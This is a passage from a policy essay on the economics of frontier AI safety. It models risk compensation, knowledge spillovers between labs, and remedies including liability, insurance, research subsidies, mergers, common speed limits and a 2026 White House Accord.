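Racing labs still kept roughly two thirds or more of the safety gain, whereas the restrained players in the other models sometimes lost all of it. This fits Trammell's point about limits, because Gan's labs were already moving fast and had less caution to give up.

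### What this means for knowledge that spreads

Gan's improvement reached every lab at once, like a published finding that rivals can use in full (β = 1). Such a finding lowers every lab's risk, but it may also lead them all to develop AI faster. In the free-riding described earlier, labs instead used each other's findings to save money on research.

The method in the opening example prevented $50 billion of expected losses across four labs. If faster development by all four offset 30% of that reduction, the method would prevent $35 billion. The lab that developed it would still be at least $200 million better off, since it would speed up only if doing so were profitable. The losses prevented would fall from 250 times the lab's own benefit to at most 175 times, so the lab would still have far too little reason to fund the project.

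The conclusion changes if rivals more than cancel out the safety gain. Suppose the method makes each of the three rivals so confident that its chance of causing a catastrophe rises from 2% to 2.02% instead of falling to 1.99%. Together they add $60 billion of expected losses, three times the $20 billion the method saves at the lab that developed it. Unless the world gained more than $40 billion from faster development, the lab would have been right to turn the project down. The knowledge spillover would then harm others, and labs that ignored it could do too much safety research.

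For this reason, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a safety finding with rival powers until it substantially reduces the danger. They do not think sharing is always harmful, and it should usually help in a bitter race.

### Which findings are most likely to speed labs up

Risk compensation is most likely when a safety finding also makes models more useful. In Trammell's model, raising S from 4 to 8 led the lab to build four steps, with a 39% chance of catastrophe. If the same finding also doubled the profit from each step to $2 trillion, the lab would build six steps and the chance would rise to 53%.

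The most obvious possible example is training on human feedback. Trammell suggests that it may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models by making models more reliable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives truthfulness as another example, since making a model more truthful can also make it more capable in general. It recommends that safety researchers avoid such side effects and look for improvements that would not have happened anyway.

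*Safetywashing* (2024) suggests checking whether models' scores on a safety test rise closely with their general capability. If they do, ordinary progress will probably improve that kind of safety without special effort, and researchers may do more good by working on problems that persist as models improve.

A safety finding can speed a lab up even when it isn't useful to customers. A reliable method for controlling a very powerful system, for example, may be all a lab needs before it builds one. Other things equal, Trammell therefore favours work that greatly improves the safety of systems a lab was going to release anyway, but not of systems it was too frightened to release. Tests that reveal unexpected dangers should be less likely to lead a lab to compensate by taking more risks, because they can make it more cautious.

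*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) presents an extreme version of this worry, in which safety measures make an eventual failure worse. A climber who is bound to fall is better off falling from four feet than from a height that could kill her, so chalk that improves her grip could harm her by letting her climb higher. Likewise, a safety measure might postpone an AI system's first serious failure until the system is powerful enough to do far more damage. The argument depends on failure being inevitable. The comparison doesn't hold if safety research can prevent the failure altogether, or if people learn from small failures along the way.

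Nobody seems to have measured risk compensation at AI labs. Trammell reports that safety measures in other fields usually do some good overall, although the evidence for strong compensation is better in NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can win the race. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment is a rough test of risk compensation in an AI race. Players were about as reckless at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%, which suggests little compensation. They seemed somewhat more reckless at 10%, but after the first round the difference was not statistically significant.

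In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safety measures fell behind its models, which implied that better safety measures would let development resume. If a lab kept such a promise, its policy would turn advances in safety knowledge into faster development. Whether this raised the risk would depend on how well the lab judged that its safety measures had caught up.

Even a careful study could miss the effect, because labs may take months or years to respond to a finding. Until they respond, they are safer. A researcher who sees no change in labs' plans soon after publishing a method can't tell whether they will later use it to speed up development.

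## Which remedies repair which failure

Environmental policy faces a similar pair of market failures, one in pollution and one in research. Jaffe and colleagues conclude that markets underprovide clean technology for both reasons, so governments need a portfolio of policies. They expect the most important policy to be a price on emissions, accompanied by support for research.

### One instrument for each failure

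In an essay for the environmental magazine Grist, one of Jaffe's co-authors later stated the general principle that two market failures require two policy instruments. The essay cites several studies, including one by Carolyn Fischer and Richard Newell, which found that combining a carbon price with research support was more cost-effective than using either alone.

The opening example shows why one remedy isn't enough. The testing method prevented $20 billion of expected losses at the lab that developed it and $30 billion at its rivals. Suppose the lab could make its own systems equally safe with a precaution, such as longer monitoring, that doesn't help its rivals. The method would then be worth up to $50 billion to the world, and the precaution up to $20 billion.

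If the lab had to pay for all the damage its systems caused, it would spend up to $20 billion on either the precaution or the method, which is the right limit for the precaution but too low for the method. Charging the lab two and a half times the damage would correct its spending on the method, but it would then pay up to $50 billion for a precaution worth $20 billion. A research subsidy alone could get the method funded, but the lab would still refuse to spend more than $200 million on the precaution. The government could correct both decisions by charging the lab for the full damage and paying 60% of its research costs.

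The two instruments also support each other. Jaffe and colleagues point out that a share of a large return is a stronger incentive than the same share of a small one, so a price on emissions encourages research even if inventors capture only part of its value. In the running model with four labs and β = ½, full liability raises each lab's research spending from $26 billion to $99 billion, even though rivals still pay nothing for what they learn from its research.

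Charging AI labs for the harm they cause is harder than charging polluters. A power station emits carbon every day, so a regulator can measure the emissions and bill for each tonne. A lab may do no damage until a catastrophe, and by then it may be bankrupt or everyone who could bill it may be dead.

The closest equivalent to an emissions tax would be a charge on a lab's risk of causing a catastrophe, payable in advance. At a 4% chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe, the charge would be $4 trillion, four times what the lab is worth. At 0.04%, it would be $40 billion. The lab could therefore afford to operate only if it kept its risk low, which is what the tax should achieve. But nobody can measure a lab's risk well enough to tell 4% from 0.04%. Jaffe and colleagues had a related doubt about climate change. They found it hard to see how markets would supply the technology needed to address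 its catastrophic effects, even if environmental policy sent the right signals about expected costs.

### Repairing one failure at a time

The table shows what each repair would achieve in the running model if it worked perfectly, assuming that β = ½ and that each lab loses its stake only in its own accidents.

| What labs count | Total risk, 2 labs | Total risk, 4 labs | Total risk, 8 labs |
|---|---|---|---|
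| Only their own stakes | 4% | 16% | 64% |
| Their own stakes and what their research saves their rivals | 2.7% | 6.4% | 14% |
| The full loss from their own accidents | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.32% |
| The full loss from accidents at any lab that uses their research | 0.053% | 0.064% | 0.071% |

(The 64% is too large to add up reliably. The exact figure is 49%.)

With four labs, charging a lab for the full loss multiplies what it counts by D/L, or 100, and risk falls by the same factor. Making the lab count its rivals' savings multiplies what it counts by only 2.5.

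This ranking holds only if a catastrophe costs far more than a lab can lose. With four labs, it would reverse if the total loss were below $2.5 trillion. If the loss were $2 trillion, full liability would only halve the total risk, to 8%, while counting rivals' savings would still lower it to 6.4%. For a $20 billion accident that a large lab pays for in full, the knowledge spillover is the only failure to repair.

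If a catastrophe costs more than all the labs are worth, adding labs can't reverse the ranking. D/L is then greater than the number of labs, and the spillover factor can't exceed that number because no rival can use more than all of what a lab learns.

The second repair, making labs count their rivals' savings, is worth much less once the first is in place. On its own, it is worth $9.5 trillion to the world after paying for the extra research. If labs already face the full loss from a catastrophe, it adds only $37 billion. Research policy is therefore most valuable where governments can't make labs bear that loss. Jaffe and colleagues made the same argument about climate policy in 2004, when much of the world had put off pricing carbon and support for technology was one of the main policies still available, though they warned that such support can be an expensive substitute for a carbon price.

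### Liability and near misses

Liability addresses the catastrophe externality, but ordinary liability can't produce the 0.16% in the table because a lab can't pay more than it is worth.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk. The lab would pay while it still had money, and the state would not have to wait for a disaster.

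Suppose a near miss had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $100 trillion catastrophe. The extra damages would be $100 billion, which a lab worth $1 trillion could pay. If near misses and catastrophes have the same causes, a lab that halves its risk of one also halves its risk of the other, and on average it pays for the full risk it creates. But at a chance of 1 in 100, the damages would equal the lab's entire value, and at any higher chance it couldn't pay them in full. New entrants make this remedy harder to use because each lab can pay less. With eight labs worth $500 billion each, a lab could pay in full only up to a chance of 1 in 200.

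The damages also depend on odds that no court knows. If each of the 80 incidents in California's complaint against OpenAI had one chance in 1,000 of becoming a catastrophe, the damages would be $8 trillion, twice the value of the industry in the running model. At one chance in 100,000, they would be $80 billion.

Near-miss damages could also worsen the second failure, that safety knowledge benefits rivals. A lab that might owe $100 billion for an incident has a strong reason to hide it, and if it does, other labs can't learn from it. Full liability also gives labs more reason to keep their research secret, which leads them to duplicate each other's work.

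For smaller accidents, new liability may change less than expected. When Tsoy made the supplier of a language model liable for its customers' accidents, the results were similar to those without liability, because customers already passed some of the cost back to the supplier through lower fees.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurer charges a lab now for losses that may come later. It can also inspect the lab, set conditions and refuse cover. Trout argues that insurance can make an industry safer if this supervision outweighs the moral hazard of having someone else pay for accidents.

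The insurance premium alone would do little to prevent a catastrophe. If the premium matched the risk, a lab with a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe would pay $800 million for the $20 billion of cover that commercial insurers could offer. Reducing its risk to 0.04% would save the lab nearly all of that $800 million, but would cost it another $184 billion if its rivals did no more research.

The insurer's incentives are also weak. It would lose $20 billion in a catastrophe that cost the lab $1 trillion and the world $100 trillion, so it would have less reason than the lab to insist on expensive precautions. Its supervision could still help if the lab's managers were overconfident and the insurer was not. Insurance is more promising for accidents within the policy's limit. If insured, a start-up worth $6 billion that might do $20 billion of damage would have to pay for the whole risk instead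 of less than a third of it.

Trout's proposal is narrower than general compulsory insurance because it would apply to a few major developers and cover catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. It would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the companies it insures. It would also bar a lab from meeting the requirement through an insurer that covers only that lab.

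A mutual could address both failures, because its members pay for each other's accidents and can fund research that helps them all. If each of the four labs had to contribute a tenth of its value whenever another caused a catastrophe, each would have some reason to share safety findings and watch its rivals, but total risk would fall only from 16% to about 14%. If the mutual also chose research on behalf of all its members, risk could fall to 6.4%. It could not go much lower unless the law or the mutual's rules made members count losses to outsiders. Mandatory membership would bring in new labs, whereas a voluntary mutual might lose its most careless members first.

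Critics of regulation by insurance have found cases in which insurers underpriced risk to win business, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. A single mutual insurer would avoid price competition, but established labs might use their control of it to make cover expensive for newcomers. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could benefit from a mandate, although Trout says it did not fund the research. Trout acknowledges that insurance sometimes makes behaviour worse and that the market is unlikely to produce the proposed insurer on its own.

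### Research subsidies

If the government paid 60% of the cost of safety research, each of the four labs would behave as if it counted its rivals' savings from its research. Total risk would fall to 6.4%, and taxpayers would pay $97 billion of the $162 billion spent on research. The subsidy would be well worth its cost if it prevented $9.6 trillion of expected losses.

For research, a subsidy can even make up for missing liability. To cut total risk to 0.064% by subsidy alone, the government would have to pay 99.6% of the cost, or $455 billion. If labs were fully liable, the right subsidy would rise from 60% with four labs to 78% with eight, because each additional lab uses everyone's findings for free.

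Research subsidies don't give a lab a reason to be careful with its own models. Jaffe and colleagues note the same weakness in subsidies for clean equipment, which, unlike a price on emissions, don't discourage people from using polluting equipment. A lab with a generous research grant could still release a model that needed two months of testing after only two weeks. It might also use what it learned from the research to develop more dangerous systems sooner.

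Some of the money may also go to higher pay instead of more research. It takes years to train a scientist, so a sudden increase in funding may mostly lead labs to bid for the same people. Jaffe and colleagues recommend subsidising education and training at the same time.

Governments also have a mixed record of choosing what to fund. In the 1970s the United States wasted huge sums on breeder reactors and synthetic fuels, but its research on solar cells brought significant benefits. A later review of federal energy research found only a handful of very valuable programmes, but their benefits justified the cost of the whole portfolio. Jaffe and colleagues observe that the successful programmes tended to involve many companies rather than a single contractor, which helped keep the results commercially useful.

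That last lesson may not carry over to alignment. Solar cells have buyers, but a method for detecting deception may have great social value and almost no commercial value. Jaffe and colleagues suggest public laboratories or direct contracts for research that companies would never find profitable, which includes much exploratory alignment work. Subsidies to labs suit research that they would partly fund anyway, but such research is also the most easily confused with product development. A lab that recovered 60% of its safety costs would have a strong incentive to classify work on a more obedient chatbot as alignment.

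### Joint research and competition law

Labs could correct the knowledge spillover without public money by choosing their safety research together. With β = ½, total risk would fall to 6.4%, the same as with the 60% subsidy. If the labs also shared everything they learned, risk would fall to 4%, and the research would cost $120 billion in total. Eight labs that did both would reach 8%, compared with 14% if only half of each finding spread. Joint research therefore becomes more valuable as more labs enter, but more labs also have to agree on who pays.

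*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes several ways labs could cooperate directly. They might test each other's models, share reports of incidents and near misses, exchange alignment methods or pool computing power for safety work. They could also build models together for safety tests. Direct cooperation can go deeper than work through an industry body, since two labs can make binding commitments and exchange technical help.

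American competition law is an obstacle to coordination on safety, or at least labs fear that it is. Felstead identifies possible objections to agreements that restrict output, fix prices, divide up markets or exchange commercially sensitive information. The possibility of an investigation might deter a lab even from a legal safety project. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what safety coordination existing law allows.

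The legal risk seems smaller for research than for some other kinds of cooperation. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

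Regulators have good reason to scrutinize cooperation between labs. When research mainly wins customers, rivals may agree to do less of it, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin found at low spillover rates. Joint work on preventing catastrophes raises less of this concern because it wins few customers. But even labs that cooperate honestly count only their own losses, $4 trillion of the $100 trillion.

### Mergers

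A merger gives each remaining lab a larger stake and lets former rivals use each other's findings inside one company. In the running model, merging four equal labs into two would reduce total risk from 16% to 4%, and merging all four into one would reduce it to 1%. The gap would shrink from 250 to 75 and then to 25.

No merger between labs can remove the remaining factor of 25, because it comes from catastrophe losses that fall on outsiders. Four separate labs that faced the full loss would be about six times as safe as the merged lab. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, in some environments, welfare can be improved by consolidation, limits on resources, devices that help firms keep commitments, or the cautious entry of a public developer. A publicly owned lab wouldn't have to ignore losses to outsiders.

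A single lab could charge customers more and would face less competitive pressure to improve its products. It might also pursue fewer approaches to safety. A government would find it harder to let the lab fail. If the owners expected a rescue to preserve three quarters of the company's value, they would again have $1 trillion at stake, and the lab would stop its research at a 4% risk.

There is little political support in the United States for reducing the number of labs. In March 2026 a White House official, Ryan Baasch, called it a blessing to have at least five frontier labs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He was talking about competition, for which five labs may well be better than four, but in the running model a fifth lab would raise total risk from 16% to 25%.

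### A common rule on speed

A rule that slows every lab equally addresses the race for first place and the part of the externality that labs impose on one another. In Gan's main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the common rule that is best for the labs, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

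If the number of labs doesn't change the industry's hazard at a given pace, the rule becomes more valuable as more labs enter, because racing grows more dangerous while the chance of catastrophe under the rule stays at 6%. A milder rule, under which the labs could delay their arrival by at most a year, would do much less, leaving the chance of catastrophe at 47% or higher.

One lab acting alone can't achieve much either. If one of the three cut its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, about a quarter as far as it would fall under a rule that bound all three. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. Even under a binding rule, a lab could improve its odds of winning by cheating secretly, so someone would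 have to monitor every lab's computing power. That becomes harder with more labs, especially if some are abroad.

Labs also need legal permission before they can agree on a slowdown themselves. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so they could slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," implying that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time.

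The suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that slows every lab equally also protects whichever lab is ahead. But Gan's results show that a lab could sincerely want such a rule and still refuse to slow down alone. A government could avoid part of the problem by setting the limit itself. It could then count both the losses to the public that the labs' preferred rule leaves out and what the public would lose by waiting longer for AI's benefits.

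### Publishing capability findings

Gan proves that labs would slow to the same pace without a speed limit if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. They would then all work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead.

Immediate publication would also remove the between-lab part of the externality. Suppose one of three labs cuts its research enough to delay the shared frontier by a third of a month. Compared with a full month's delay, this reduces the industry's hazard by a third as much and delays the lab's own profits by a third as long. Because the benefit and the delay shrink in the same proportion, the lab makes the same choice as the three would make together. With separate frontiers, a lab that waited a month would delay its own profits by the full month but reduce the industry's hazard by only a third as much as if all three waited. Removing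 the contest alone would therefore leave labs putting 0.33% of their computing power into capability research, compared with 0.06% under full publication.

This remedy amounts to a deliberate knowledge spillover. A lab that can't keep its findings to itself has less reason to do research, which is harmful when the research makes AI safer but may be useful when it makes AI more dangerous.

Gan describes this as an ideal that real publication would fall short of. If a lab publishes its findings six months late, it has a six-month head start, which brings back part of the race. A lab that used its rivals' findings but hid its own would get ahead of all of them, so the law would have to compel publication and somehow detect private research. Foreign rivals would also read what the labs published.

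Gan's model also has a fixed number of labs, but publishing the recipe for a frontier model would make it cheaper to start a new lab, and small start-ups buy no safety research in the running model. Publication could also give dangerous abilities directly to criminals, and the labs would still ignore losses to the rest of the world. Publishing safety findings has fewer of these drawbacks, but it would not slow the race.

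### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Gan describes four layers of controls and audits in the one-page text. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent outsider then audits or evaluates the company, and an independent committee of its board oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. The accord includes no penalties and no limit on speed.

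It therefore does little about the catastrophe externality. A lab that broke its promise would lose some reputation, but its stake in a catastrophe would not change. The audits might help a court establish which lab was at fault and whether it had ignored a warning. If the lab's stake had shrunk because the harm was hard to trace, this could restore it, but could not raise it above what the lab is worth.

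The regular meetings are more relevant to the knowledge spillover, because they should help safety methods spread. This lowers total risk if any catastrophe would ruin all the labs. If labs fear only their own accidents, they respond to a higher spillover rate by cutting research, and total risk stays the same. The meetings don't compensate labs for their discoveries in either case, and Gan notes that they may raise antitrust concerns.

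The accord also does not address the race between labs. Audits might lead labs to do more safety work, but in Gan's model, raising the share of computing power used for safety from 5% to 10% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 67.5%. Racing labs respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 59%.

Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". Its text mentions that laws or regulations may follow. In Tsoy's model, which leaves out catastrophes, a legal minimum standard leads companies to invest more in safety, but a strict one cuts their profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. A law that only made the four layers compulsory would also bind future entrants, but it would still let each lab go as fast as it liked.

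The best argument for the accord is that most of the stronger remedies need someone who can judge how dangerous a lab is. Without some idea of the odds of a catastrophe, a court can't set damages for a near miss and an insurer can't price a policy. Outside auditors with several years' experience inside the labs might help with both. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so courts, insurers and customers may never see them.
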